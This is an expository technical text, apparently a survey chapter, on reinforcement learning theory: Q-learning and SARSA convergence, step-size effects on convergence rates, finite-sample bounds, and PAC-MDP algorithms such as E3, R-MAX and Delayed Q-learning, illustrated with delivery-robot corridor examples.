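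According to Tsitsiklis, the 1992 proof implicitly assumes that the sequence of step sizes for each state-action pair is fixed in advance. Since an entry that the learner does not update has step size 0, this would rule out any learner that chooses its actions based on what it has seen, and even one that follows a simulated run. Tsitsiklis's 1994 proof also removes this restriction, so the learner may use everything that has happened so far to choose a pair, as long as it chooses before it sees the next sample.

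### Watkins and Dayan's card game

Watkins and Dayan's own proof uses an imaginary card game called the action-replay process. Each card records one experience, with its state, action, reward, next state and step size, and the cards are stacked in order with the latest on top. The bottom card holds the initial table. To take action a in state s, a player goes down from the top to the first card that shows this pair and tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α, the step size on the card. On heads, the player collects the reward, moves to the next state and continues with only the cards below. On tails, the player discards the card and looks for the next match. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the initial estimate Q₀(s, a), and the game ends. With n experiences in the deck, the optimal value of taking action a in state s is exactly Qₙ(s, a). This is because, if the top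 card matches, heads gives r + γ·max_b Qₙ₋₁(s′, b) and tails gives Qₙ₋₁(s, a), and weighting them by α and 1−α reproduces the Q-learning update. As the deck grows, the game's rewards and transition probabilities approach those of the real MDP, and the player typically makes so many moves before reaching the bottom card that discounting makes its effect negligible. The values of the game therefore approach Q*.

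### A machine-checked proof

Proofs of this kind are delicate, and published ones have contained errors. *Errata* (Tsitsiklis, 2008) corrects the proof of a lemma from the 1994 paper, where only the case γ = 1 needed repair. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) gives further examples, including an erratum that withdraws a main result of a peer-reviewed paper on another algorithm. Zhang wrote a convergence proof for Q-learning in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and describes it as the first formal verification of this result. *Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem* (2022) had already verified a theorem by Aryeh Dvoretzky that implies convergence for some versions of Q-learning, but according to Zhang, nobody had formally derived convergence from it.

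The verified theorem is narrower than the one on paper. It assumes that the learner follows a fixed policy under which it can get from any state-action pair to any other, and that its visits don't fall into a fixed cycle. The step size is 1/(t+2)^ν, with ν strictly between 2/3 and 1, where t is the total time elapsed rather than the number of visits to the pair. (Zhang also verified a version for independent samples, which allows any step sizes that meet the Robbins-Monro conditions.) The lower limit of 2/3 comes from the method of proof. For ν of 1/2 or less, the squares of the step sizes no longer have a finite sum, and Zhang refers to a 2024 method by Lauand and Meyn for that case. So the condition on the squares is sufficient, but apparently not always necessary.

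Some steps that look obvious on paper took a lot of work to justify in Lean. Multiplying a few matrices gives the average outcome several steps ahead in a finite Markov chain, but justifying this took about 1,000 lines, roughly a tenth of the project. Zhang expects that the framework will need major changes to handle learners whose policy changes as they learn.

### Good estimates, bad behavior

Once the table is accurate enough, the learner can read an optimal policy from it. In the robot example, moving forward is worth about 0.45 more than waiting, so when every entry is within 0.22 of its optimal value, the larger entry must belong to the better action. If the learner outputs the policy that picks the action with the largest entry in each state, it will therefore output only optimal policies from some time on. This is convergence in the limit as Alur and colleagues define it.

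Even when Q-learning converges to the optimal values, the policy the robot follows can remain poor forever. Q-learning is an off-policy algorithm, so it can learn the value of the best policy while following a different one. A robot that tosses a fair coin in the corridor to decide between moving and waiting meets the theorem's exploration condition, because it tries both actions infinitely often. Its table converges to Q*, but the policy it follows has a value of only 2.88 from the corridor, compared with 4.48 for the optimal policy. A robot already delivering real parcels has to start using what it has learned, without ever giving up exploration entirely.

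Singh and colleagues state this requirement precisely. A way of choosing actions is "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", or GLIE, if

1. the learner tries every action infinitely often in each state that it visits infinitely often, and
2. in the limit, with probability 1, it chooses the action with the largest entry in its table.

A simple schedule that satisfies both conditions is to pick a random action with probability c/n at the nth visit to a state, where c is a constant between 0 and 1, and otherwise the action with the largest entry. (Practitioners call this ε-greedy exploration, where ε is the probability of a random action, not the accuracy of a policy.) Since c/n tends to 0, the learner becomes greedy. With m actions, each has a probability of at least c/(nm) at the nth visit, and these probabilities sum to infinity. The choices aren't independent, because each depends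 on what the learner has seen before, but an extension of the Borel–Cantelli lemma to dependent events implies that the learner tries each action infinitely often. Singh and colleagues also assume that every state can be reached from every other, so that the learner keeps returning to all of them.

The learner explores infinitely often, but extremely rarely. With c = 0.5, it makes about seven random choices in its first million visits to a state, and fewer than four more by the billionth visit. If the probability shrank like c/n² instead, the learner would explore only finitely often and could get stuck like the greedy lever-puller.

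Combined with a GLIE schedule, Q-learning converges in both respects: its table approaches Q*, and its executed policy approaches an optimal one.

### SARSA

An on-policy algorithm learns the value of what it actually does. The best-known example is SARSA, named after the sequence of state, action, reward, state and action that each update uses:

Q(s, a) ← (1−α)·Q(s, a) + α·[ r + γ·Q(s′, a′) ].

Here a′ is the action the learner actually takes in s′, which may be exploratory. Q-learning instead uses the action with the highest table value in s′, whether or not the learner takes it.

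Singh and colleagues prove that if exploration is GLIE, SARSA's table converges to Q* with probability 1 and its executed policy converges to an optimal one. The other conditions are much the same as for Q-learning: finitely many states and actions, a table, the same step sizes as before, and rewards with finite variance. The proof treats SARSA as Q-learning with an extra error in each target, γ·[ Q(s′, a′) − max_b Q(s′, b) ], which is 0 whenever the learner acts greedily. The average error tends to 0 because exploratory actions become rarer and the table stays bounded. They show that the table stays bounded by placing it between two other tables that update the same entries in the same order, one using the usual Q-learning rule and the other using a minimum in place of the maximum.

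Singh and colleagues show that if SARSA keeps exploring at a fixed rate, it converges to the best policy among those that must explore at that rate, which can differ from the optimal policy. In one state of their three-state example with γ = 0.9, the riskier action is worth 75.8 and the safer one 74.9 if the learner never explores. The riskier action leads to a state where a random move can reduce the return, so when half of all actions are exploratory, the safer action is worth more, at 58.8 against 58.6. Similarly, a robot that sometimes moves at random should keep away from a stairwell, even if the shortest route passes it.

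Continued exploration lets the learner notice if the environment changes. But the theorem still requires the step sizes to shrink to 0. Singh and colleagues call the combination somewhat self-contradictory, because in the limit the learner keeps exploring without being able to learn from what it finds.

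## How long can convergence in the limit take?

The step sizes 1/t and t^−0.6 both meet the conditions of the convergence theorem for Q-learning, since their sums are infinite and the sums of their squares are finite. But in an example with only one state and one action, Q-learning takes about 300 updates to remove nine tenths of its initial error with step size t^−0.6, and about 5 billion with step size 1/t.

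### One state, one action, no reward

Suppose that an MDP has one state, one action and a reward of 0. The true value is 0, but the learner's only table entry starts at 1. Nothing here is random. The next state is always the same state, so every target is γ times the current entry, and the update becomes

Q ← (1−α)·Q + α·γQ = (1 − α(1−γ))·Q.

With α = 1/t, the error after n updates is

(1 − (1−γ)/1) · (1 − (1−γ)/2) · … · (1 − (1−γ)/n) ≈ exp( −(1−γ)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) ) ≈ n^−(1−γ),

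because 1−x is close to e^−x for small x, and 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n grows like ln n. Wainwright (2019), in *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators*, uses the same calculation to explain why this step size does so badly. To cut the error to a tenth, the learner needs about 10^(1/(1−γ)) updates, which is 10¹⁰ for γ = 0.9 and 10¹⁰⁰ for γ = 0.99. Multiplying out the product without the approximations gives about half as many.

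With α = t^−0.6, the step sizes add up to roughly n^0.4/0.4, so the error is about exp(−(1−γ)·n^0.4/0.4). Setting this to 1/10 gives n = (0.4·ln 10/(1−γ))^2.5, which is about 260 for γ = 0.9 and 81,000 for γ = 0.99. The exact figures are slightly higher.

A small change to the first schedule does better still. With α = 1/(1+(1−γ)t), update t multiplies the error by (1+(1−γ)(t−1))/(1+(1−γ)t). Each numerator cancels the previous denominator, so the error after n updates is exactly 1/(1+(1−γ)n).

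| Step size | Updates to cut the error to a tenth, γ = 0.9 | The same, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t | about 5 × 10⁹ | about 6 × 10⁹⁹ |
| t^−0.6 | 309 | about 83,000 |
| 1/(1+(1−γ)t) | 90 | 900 |

A computer that makes a billion updates per second would need five seconds for the first entry in the table and about 1,600 years to cut the error to a hundredth. At γ = 0.99, the estimate would still be 0.81 after a billion updates.

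With step size 1/t, the table entry is the plain average of all targets so far. Averaging is a sensible way to estimate a lever's payout because every pull is equally informative. But Q-learning computes its targets from its own table, so the early targets are the least accurate, and a plain average gives them as much weight as later ones.

### From a wrong value to a wrong policy

With only one action, the policy is optimal however bad the estimate is. Now suppose a robot can either hand over its parcel for a reward of 0.5 and stop, or enter an empty room and stay there forever without reward. Let γ = 0.99, and let the learner update every entry in each iteration with α = 1/t. The entry for staying in the room starts at 1, and all others start at 0. The learner meets every condition of the theorem and will eventually output only the optimal policy, but the entry for entering the room stays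 above 0.5 for more than 10²⁹ iterations, during which the learner outputs the policy of entering the room.

Starting every entry at 0 would solve this example, but noise has the same effect as a wrong initial value. Go back to one state and one action, and let the reward be random. With step size 1/t, the noise from update k enters with weight 1/k and then shrinks like (k/t)^(1−γ). Adding up the variances gives a total proportional to

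t^−2(1−γ) · (1 + 2^−2γ + 3^−2γ + … + t^−2γ).

If γ is above 1/2, the sum in brackets stays finite. The earliest noise then dominates, and the typical error falls like t^−(1−γ), as it did for a wrong initial value. The error falls like 1/√t, the usual rate for averages, only if γ is below 1/2. *Q-learning with Uniformly Bounded Variance* (2020) shows that for Q-learning in general, with step size 1/t and γ close to 1, the mean squared error also falls much more slowly than the optimal rate of 1/t.

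For a step size of c/t, the initial error shrinks like t^(−c(1−γ)), so the constant c matters as much as the form of the schedule. *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence* (2025) finds a similar threshold for a version of Q-learning that maximizes average reward without discounting. Convergence can be arbitrarily slow if the constant is below the threshold, while above it the mean squared error falls at nearly the optimal rate. With discounted reward, the learner knows γ and can use it to choose c.

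### The first rates

Szepesvári (1997), in *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, showed that the error of Q-learning is at most of order

1/t^(R(1−γ)) if R(1−γ) < 1/2, and √(log log t / t) otherwise.

Here R is the frequency of the least visited state-action pair divided by that of the most visited one. If the learner visits all pairs equally often, R is 1 and the exponent is 1−γ, as in the example. If it visits one pair a tenth as often as another, R is at most 0.1, and for γ = 0.9 the bound falls no faster than t^−0.01. Szepesvári notes that this upper bound isn't strict, so a learner with uneven visits may do better. The rate is also asymptotic, and the constant in front may depend on the MDP, so it doesn't give the number of samples needed to reach a given error.

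Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, proved finite-time bounds showing that the time Q-learning needs grows exponentially with the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) if the step size is 1/t, but only polynomially if it is 1/t^ω with ω between 1/2 and 1. They also gave a simple example in which the exponential growth occurs, so it is not a weakness of the proof.

For a generative model that supplies one sample for every state-action pair in each iteration, their polynomial bound on the total number of samples is, up to logarithmic factors,

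|S||A| · [ (1/((1−γ)⁴ε²))^(1/ω) + (1/(1−γ))^(1/(1−ω)) ].

The first term is the time needed to average out the noise, and the second is the time needed for the initial table's influence to fade. A larger ω shortens the first and lengthens the second. For ω = 0.6, the second term has the power 2.5 from the one-state example. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2021) calculates that ω = 0.8 gives the best dependence on the horizon, with a total of order |S||A|/((1−γ)⁵ε^2.5).

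### Why the fourth power?

Wainwright analyzed the rescaled step size 1/(1+(1−γ)t) and removed the extra half power of 1/ε. For small ε, the resulting bound on the number of iterations is of order σ²/((1−γ)³ε²), where σ² is the largest variance of a single target computed from Q*. Values can be as large as 1/(1−γ), so σ² can be of order 1/(1−γ)², and the worst-case bound then grows with the fifth power of the horizon. In simulations on an MDP designed to be hard, however, Wainwright observed growth with the fourth power, and knew of no MDP that required the fifth.

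Li and colleagues settled the question. They proved that

|S||A|/((1−γ)⁴ε²)

samples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, to bring every table entry within ε of its optimal value with probability at least 1−δ. Earlier proofs had replaced the errors by their largest entry at every step. Li and colleagues instead tracked how the errors combine over many steps, which saved a factor of 1/(1−γ). Their theorem covers rescaled step sizes and suitable constant ones, for ε up to 1. Chen and colleagues have since extended it to all ε up to 1/(1−γ).

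Li and colleagues also constructed a four-state MDP in which Q-learning cannot do better than the fourth power. In the crucial state, the learner has two identical actions. Each gives a reward of 1 and usually keeps the learner in that state, but sometimes moves it to a state where it gets no further reward. With γ = 0.9, the learner stays with probability 0.963, and the true value of either action is 7.5. Q-learning keeps a separate noisy estimate for each action and uses the larger one in its targets. The larger estimate is too high on average, and this error carries over into later targets. If every state has just one action, there is no maximum to take, and the same method needs only the third power.

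This lower bound applies to the final table, and to constant and rescaled step sizes, so it doesn't rule out improved versions of the algorithm. *A Statistical Analysis of Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Q-learning* (2021) considers a learner that uses polynomial step sizes and reports the average of all its tables. For long runs, the learner's error matches a lower bound specific to the MDP. Another remedy, variance reduction, computes a reference table from a large batch of samples and then uses further samples to correct it. Chen and colleagues report that this achieves the third power for ε up to 1, the best possible for any algorithm.

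These theorems don't give a specific number of samples, like the 738 pulls per lever, because they contain a constant that the proofs leave unspecified. They do show how the number grows. Going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 multiplies it by about 10,000. The theorems also concern the accuracy of the table. If every entry is within ε of its optimal value, the policy that picks the largest entry in each state can lose up to 2ε at every step, or 2ε/(1−γ) in total. To guarantee an ε-optimal policy in this way, the table must be accurate to within ε(1−γ)/2, which raises the power of 1/(1−γ) in the number of samples from four to six.

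### Two statements about one algorithm

An algorithm can satisfy a finite-sample bound without converging. Li and colleagues' bound holds for a constant step size of order (1−γ)³ε², up to logarithmic factors. With a constant step size, the noise in the table never vanishes, so the table does not in general converge to Q*. With step size 1/t, the table converges with probability 1, but the time this takes can grow exponentially with the horizon.

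The same run can also have both an asymptotic and a finite-sample guarantee. Li and colleagues extend their finite-sample bound to step sizes of order log³(t+1)/((1−γ)t), which the learner can choose without knowing ε, δ or the length of the run. These step sizes have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares, so the convergence theorem also applies. "Asymptotic" and "finite-sample" therefore describe what has been proved about an algorithm rather than the kind of algorithm it is.

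Even with the step size 1/t, a learner can have a PAC guarantee under the broad definition of Alur and colleagues, which allows h to be any function. With a generative model, Even-Dar and Mansour's exponential bound depends on γ, ε, δ and the size of the problem, but not on the transition probabilities. A learner could therefore run for that many iterations and keep its final policy from then on, though the guarantee would be useless in practice.

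### Learning from a single stream

Without a generative model, the learner has to wait until its experience takes it to each state-action pair. Suppose that it follows a fixed policy while it updates its table, and let μ_min be the share of steps that it spends, in the long run, on the pair it visits least. Li and colleagues show that, up to logarithmic factors, it needs

1/(μ_min(1−γ)⁴ε²) + t_mix/(μ_min(1−γ))

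steps. The first term is the bound for a generative model with 1/μ_min in place of |S||A|. The mixing time t_mix in the second term is roughly how long it takes until the starting point no longer affects where the learner is likely to be.

Another measure of the wait is the cover time, t_cover. In any stretch of t_cover steps, the learner visits every state-action pair at least once with probability at least 1/2. *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2020) proves a bound proportional to t_cover. This improves on Even-Dar and Mansour's bound for a single stream by a factor of order t_cover^3.29. For a cover time of 1,000 steps, t_cover^3.29 is about 7 billion.

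Peng (2026), in *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning*, improves Li and colleagues' bound by replacing its second term with a hitting time. This is the longest average time to get from one state-action pair to another when the stream of experience runs backward. The change removes a factor of 1/(1−γ), and the improvement can be much larger when the learner moves in a nearly regular cycle. In Peng's example, the learner alternates between two states and only rarely stays put. As staying put becomes rarer, the mixing time grows without limit, but the hitting time remains at 4 steps. Peng also proves a lower bound showing that no choice of step sizes can avoid the wait for unvisited pairs. This wait can be very long even in a small MDP if a pair can be reached only after many successive choices.

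Li and colleagues' step size for a single stream depends on μ_min, which the learner doesn't know. Under Peng's rule, the learner spends the first half of its run counting how often it visits each pair, sets a constant step size from the smallest count, and then starts again from a table of zeros. Peng proves that this rule achieves the same rate without knowledge of μ_min, ε or δ.

But the run length the theorem requires still depends on μ_min and the hitting time, which depend on the unknown transition probabilities. If the delivery robot can enter one wing of the building only when its wheels slip, μ_min tends to 0 as slips become rarer, and the bound grows without limit even though the numbers of states and actions stay the same. These single-stream results are therefore finite-sample bounds but not PAC-MDP guarantees. They require every table entry to be accurate, including entries for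 a wing that the robot may almost never enter.

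## How can a learner bound its mistakes before it knows the environment?

A learner that only has to behave well doesn't need accurate estimates for a wing it almost never enters. With γ = 0.9, no policy is worth more than 10 and the effective horizon is 10 moves. If the robot's chance of entering the wing is one in a million at each move, knowing nothing about the wing lowers the value by at most 10 × 10/1,000,000 = 0.0001. If the wing is easy to enter, the robot can soon collect samples there. PAC-MDP algorithms rely on the fact that each part of the environment is either so hard to reach that it hardly affects the value, or easy enough to reach that the learner can learn about it.

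### E3: two plans

Kearns and Singh turned the idea into an algorithm called Explicit Explore or Exploit, or E3, which proceeds as follows.

1. In a state that it doesn't yet know, the learner takes the action it has tried least often there and records the outcome. Kearns and Singh call this balanced wandering.
2. Once it has tried every action in a state m times, it counts the state as known.
3. On reaching a known state, it builds a model of the known states from the recorded frequencies. In this model, every transition out of the known states leads to one extra state with no exit.
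4. It computes two plans for the next T steps. In the exploitation plan the extra state pays nothing. In the exploration plan only the extra state pays.
5. If the exploitation plan is good enough, the learner halts and outputs it. Otherwise it follows the exploration plan for T steps, or until it reaches an unknown state and starts wandering again.

T is large enough that rewards after step T add at most ε to the value. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, T is 30.

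One of the two plans is always useful. If no plan confined to the known states comes within 0.5 of the optimum, an optimal policy must earn at least 0.5 on average from runs that leave those states. No run earns more than 10, so at least 5% of the optimal policy's runs must leave them. The exploration plan leaves at least as often, so each attempt at exploration has at least a 5% chance of producing new data. These attempts can't continue forever, because each state becomes known after a limited number of wandering steps.

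The learner would have to know the optimal value to recognize a good enough exploitation plan. Kearns and Singh remove this requirement by letting it explore first. The learner uses its model to compute the chance that the exploration plan reaches the extra state, and it explores as long as that chance exceeds a threshold. When the chance falls below the threshold, the exploitation plan must be near-optimal.

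Kearns and Singh wanted a polynomial bound and did not seriously try to keep it small. For 1,000 states, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, their formula for m gives about 10²³ tries of each action, ignoring an unspecified constant.

### R-MAX: one optimistic plan

*R-MAX* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) replaces the two plans with one. The learner starts with a model in which every action in every state earns the largest possible reward, and corrects the model as data come in. The paper studies average reward, and its algorithm also covers zero-sum games.

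In the discounted version that Strehl and colleagues analyze, the learner counts each pair of state and action separately. Its table of action values solves

Q(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P̂(s′ | s, a) · max_b Q(s′, b), if it has tried the pair at least m times,

Q(s, a) = 1/(1−γ), otherwise.

Here r̂ and P̂ are the average reward and the transition frequencies in the first m tries. The learner always takes the action with the largest entry. It doesn't need to explore at random because unknown actions get the highest possible value, so it heads for them unless sticking to known actions has a higher estimated return. It ignores data from a state-action pair after the mth try, so it replans at most once per pair and its policy eventually stops changing.

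One example is a corridor with states 1 to 4 and γ = 0.9. Moving forward leads to the next state and earns nothing, except in state 4, where it earns 1 and the learner stays put. Moving back leads to state 1 from anywhere and earns 0.1. Always moving forward is optimal and worth 7.29 from state 1, while always moving back is worth 1. Since nothing is random, m = 1 is enough. The learner starts in state 1 and breaks ties in favor of moving back.

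| Step | What the learner does | Why | Value of state 1 in the model afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Back in state 1 | Both actions look worth 10 | 10 |
| 2 | Forward from 1 | Back now looks worth 9.1, forward still 10 | 9 |
| 3 | Back from 2 | Tie at 10 | 9 |
| 4–5 | Forward from 1 and 2 | Forward from 2 is unknown | 8.1 |
| 6 | Back from 3 | Tie at 10 | 8.1 |
| 7–9 | Forward from 1, 2 and 3 | Forward from 3 is unknown | 7.29 |
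| 10 | Back from 4 | Tie at 10 | 7.29 |
| 11–14 | Forward from 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Forward from 4 is unknown | 7.29 |

After 14 steps the learner has tried all eight pairs once, and it stays in state 4 from then on. In a corridor of 20 states, the same procedure takes 230 steps. A learner that tosses a coin at every step would need about a million steps on average just to reach the last state.

In a corridor of 30 states, R-MAX would never reach the far end. After its first visit to state 23, it returns to state 1, where the nearest unknown pair is 22 steps away. From there, that pair is worth at most 10 × 0.9²² ≈ 0.98, which is less than the 1 that the learner gets by always moving back. Stopping exploration is correct here, because even the reward at the end of the corridor is worth less than 1 from state 1.

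By Kakade's count, with ε = 1, the first ten steps in the short corridor are mistakes. Step 8 counts even though the learner moves forward from state 2, as an optimal policy would, because it is about to move back from state 4. Its behavior from step 8 onward is therefore worth 5.40, compared with an optimal value of 8.1.

### The simulation lemma

If outcomes are random, one try per pair isn't enough. To choose m, we need to know how far the value of a policy can be off when the transition probabilities in the model are slightly wrong. The answer is known as the simulation lemma, after a result in Kearns and Singh's paper. Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, give an exact version. For a policy π and two MDPs that differ only in their transition probabilities, P and P̂,

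V^π(s₀) − V̂^π(s₀) = γ Σ_s w(s) · Σ_s′ [ P(s′ | s, π(s)) − P̂(s′ | s, π(s)) ] · V̂^π(s′).

V^π is the value of policy π in the real environment, and V̂^π is its value in the model. The weight w(s) is the expected number of visits to s, with later visits discounted, when the learner follows π from s₀ in the real environment.

The proof compares the two MDPs one step at a time. The first reward is the same in both, so the first step can differ only in its transition probabilities. The inner sum measures that difference, weighting each next state by its value in the model. The real process then continues from its next state, where the same comparison applies, discounted by γ. Adding up these discounted differences over all steps gives the formula.

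We can check the lemma on the robot with a corridor and a desk. In the real environment, moving forward succeeds with probability 0.9, and always moving forward is worth 4.48 from the corridor. If the probability in the model is 0.8, the value there is 4.19, which is 0.29 too low. The expected discounted number of visits to the corridor is 5.52, and in the model the desk is worth 0.58 more than the corridor. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.1 in the probability, the lemma gives the same difference, 0.9 × 5.52 × 0.1 × 0.58 = 0.29.

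A learner can't compute this in advance, but it can use a cruder bound. Suppose that for every pair, the model puts at most a share β of the probability in the wrong place. The weights add up to 1/(1−γ), and values range from 0 to 1/(1−γ), so

|V^π(s₀) − V̂^π(s₀)| ≤ γβ/(1−γ)².

In the example, the bound allows an error of 9 where the actual error is 0.29, but it holds for every policy and every MDP. To guarantee an error of at most 0.5 when γ = 0.9, β must be below about 0.0056.

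How many tries does that take? Estimating a whole distribution over next states is harder than estimating one lever's payout. Strehl and colleagues use a bound under which the required number of tries grows in proportion to the number of possible next states. For the four-state corridor with known rewards but unknown transition probabilities, it gives about 125,000 tries of each pair for 95% confidence. In general, m is of order S/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states. (The samples in a single stream aren't strictly independent, because earlier outcomes influence which pairs the learner tries again. The concentration bounds hold anyway, since each new outcome depends only on the current state and action.)

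### Near-optimal, or about to learn something

The proof uses the simulation lemma for known state-action pairs and optimism for unknown ones. Replacing an unknown pair's true value with 1/(1−γ), the largest possible value, cannot lower the values of other states. The model's value for the learner's current state is therefore never below V*, apart from a small estimation error. In the corridor, this value fell from 10 to 9, then to 8.1, and stopped at the true value of 7.29.

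Now consider the learner at some step, and let p be the chance that it tries an unknown pair within the next H steps, where H is again long enough that later rewards hardly matter. Until it tries such a pair, it gets what its model predicts, apart from small errors. Trying one can cost it at most 1/(1−γ) compared with the prediction. If the errors add up to no more than ε/2, its behavior is therefore worth at least

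V* − ε/2 − p/(1−γ).

If p, the learner's chance of trying an unknown pair soon, is at most ε(1−γ)/2, the learner's behavior is ε-optimal. So whenever the learner makes a mistake, p must be larger than that. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, p is more than 2.5% at every mistake.

Such chances can't keep arising, because the learner can try unknown pairs at most SAm times in total, where A is the number of actions. A coin that lands heads at least 2.5% of the time will produce k heads within roughly 40k tosses, with a logarithmic factor for high confidence. The number of mistakes is therefore at most of order

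SA · m · 1/(ε(1−γ)) · H,

and with m from the simulation lemma and H of order 1/(1−γ), this is S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶).

The result contains no transition probabilities. Once the robot knows the rest of the building, p stays tiny until the robot enters the rarely visited wing, and the bound already covers any mistakes it makes there.

### Delayed Q-learning

R-MAX stores a table of transition frequencies, and its bound grows with the square of the number of states. Kakade had left open whether near-optimal behavior requires as many samples as learning the transition probabilities. Strehl, Li and colleagues (2006), in *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, showed that it doesn't. Their algorithm, Delayed Q-learning, was the first model-free algorithm with a PAC-MDP guarantee, where "model-free" means using less memory than it would take to store the MDP. It needs only a few numbers per state-action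 pair.

Like R-MAX, the algorithm initially sets every table entry to 1/(1−γ) and always takes the action with the largest entry. It uses the same targets as Q-learning, but collects m of them for a state-action pair before trying to change that pair's entry. It then averages the targets, adds a small bonus ε₁, and replaces the old entry only if the result is lower by at least ε₁. If the entry isn't replaced and no entry in the table has changed since the algorithm began collecting these targets, it stops collecting data for that pair until some entry changes.

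These rules replace the shrinking step sizes of ordinary Q-learning. Averaging m targets reduces the noise, and the bonus offsets what remains, so with high probability no entry falls below its optimal value. Each change lowers an entry by at least ε₁, and no entry can become negative, so the number of changes is limited. With γ = 0.9 and ε₁ = 0.02, each entry can change at most 500 times.

The proof follows the one for R-MAX with a different definition of "known". A pair counts as known if its entry exceeds the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for the current table by no more than 3ε₁. The learner can't check this, because that requires the true transition probabilities. But if it keeps trying an unknown pair, then with high probability some entry in the table will decrease within 2m tries of that pair. Entries can decrease only a limited number of times, so the learner can try unknown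 pairs only a limited number of times, and the coin argument applies again.

The dependence on S improves because the learner estimates only the average of the targets, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in that average regardless of the number of next states. However, the learner needs a fresh batch of samples for every change, whereas R-MAX reuses the same m samples each time it replans. For the four-state corridor, with ε₁ = 0.02 and 95% confidence, the formula for m gives about 1.8 million targets per batch.

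### How many mistakes are unavoidable?

Up to constants and logarithmic factors, Strehl and colleagues give these bounds on the number of mistakes:

- R-MAX: S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶)
- Delayed Q-learning: SA/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁸)

Delayed Q-learning has the smaller bound when there are more than 1/(ε(1−γ)²) states. For ε = 0.1, that means more than 1,000 states at γ = 0.9, but more than 100,000 at γ = 0.99.

Strehl and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order (SA/ε²)·ln(S/δ). Their hard example consists of many separate bandit problems, one per state, and the environment repeatedly moves the learner to a random one, so what it learns in one state doesn't help in the others. The dependence on S matches that of Delayed Q-learning up to logarithmic factors, but the proof assumes that the learner's policy is deterministic at each step and changes only in the state the learner has just visited. They also left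 the horizon out of the bound to simplify the analysis.

Lattimore and Hutter removed both restrictions. For any algorithm there is an MDP in which, with probability at least δ, it makes a number of mistakes of order

SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) · log(1/δ).

The core of their example has four states. In the decision state, one action leads to the good state slightly more often than to the bad state, and every other action leads to either with equal probability. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step and the bad state gives 0. The learner stays in either for a long time, so a wrong choice loses at least 8ε in value. The bandit lower bound of Mannor and Tsitsiklis implies that the learner must make on the order of A/(ε²(1−γ)²) wrong choices before it can reliably find the best action.

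The last factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from a waiting state before the decision state. The learner spends about 1/(1−γ) steps there, and its actions during that time have no effect. But if it will choose wrongly when the wait ends, its behavior is already worth less than the optimum, so the waiting steps also count as mistakes, like step 8 in the corridor.

Lattimore and Hutter matched this bound with an algorithm for MDPs in which each state-action pair has at most two possible next states and the learner knows which two. The algorithm is a variant of UCRL (upper confidence reinforcement learning). It keeps a range of plausible values for each transition probability, narrows that range as it gathers data, and plans in the most favorable MDP within these ranges. It makes at most on the order of SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) mistakes, up to logarithmic factors.

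Some PAC analyses get a lower power of the horizon in their bounds by taking variance into account. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the learner stays in a rewarding state with probability 0.995 per step. A small error in this probability has a large effect on the value. But an event that almost always happens has a small variance, here about 0.005, while Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance, 0.25. With Bernstein's inequality, which uses the actual variance, the learner needs about one-fiftieth as many samples.

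Lattimore and Hutter thought the assumption of two next states was probably unnecessary. They could remove it by converting any MDP into a larger one that satisfies it, but this added roughly another factor of S to the bound. The journal version, *Near-optimal PAC bounds for discounted MDPs* (2014), has a bound proportional to the number of nonzero transition probabilities, which is close to the lower bound if each state-action pair has only a few possible next states.

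With 1,000 states, 4 actions and ε = 0.1, and without constants and logarithms, the formulas give:

| Bound | Formula | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-MAX | S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶) | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10²¹ |
| Delayed Q-learning | SA/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁸) | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10²³ |
| Lattimore and Hutter, any MDP | S²A/(ε²(1−γ)³) | 4 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Lattimore and Hutter, two next states | SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) | 4 × 10⁸ | 4 × 10¹¹ |
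| Lower bound, Lattimore and Hutter | SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) | 4 × 10⁸ | 4 × 10¹¹ |
| Lower bound, Strehl and colleagues | SA/ε² | 4 × 10⁵ | 4 × 10⁵ |

These figures leave out constants, so they aren't predictions, but they show how far apart the bounds are. At one step per second, 4 × 10⁸ mistakes would take almost 13 years, and 4 × 10¹⁵ would take about 127 million years. All of these bounds describe the worst case, and Strehl and colleagues warn that they can be far too pessimistic for MDPs in practice.

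Prior knowledge also helps. The initial entries in R-MAX and Delayed Q-learning can be lower than 1/(1−γ), as long as they are not below the true optimal values. Suppose the learner in the four-state corridor knows that the large reward is in state 4 and how many steps away it is. It can then work out that moving back can earn at most 6.66 from any state, while moving forward can earn at least 7.29. R-MAX would walk straight to state 4 and never try moving back.

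### Traps

A learner can make few mistakes and still end up in a trap. Suppose a robot is on a landing next to a staircase, with discount factor γ = 0.9. It can work, which earns 0.8 and leaves it on the landing, or roll down the stairs, which earns nothing and leaves it at the bottom, where it can never earn anything again. Working forever is worth 8 in discounted reward.

R-MAX will always send this robot down the stairs. If it breaks ties in favor of working, it has learned after m tries that working is worth 8. It still values the untried stairs at 10, so it takes them. By Kakade's count with ε = 1, the fall and the 19 steps before it are 20 mistakes, however large m is, because at each of those steps the robot has less than 7 left to earn, more than ε below the optimal 8. At the bottom it makes no further mistakes, although it earns 0.8 less per step than a robot that stayed on the landing.

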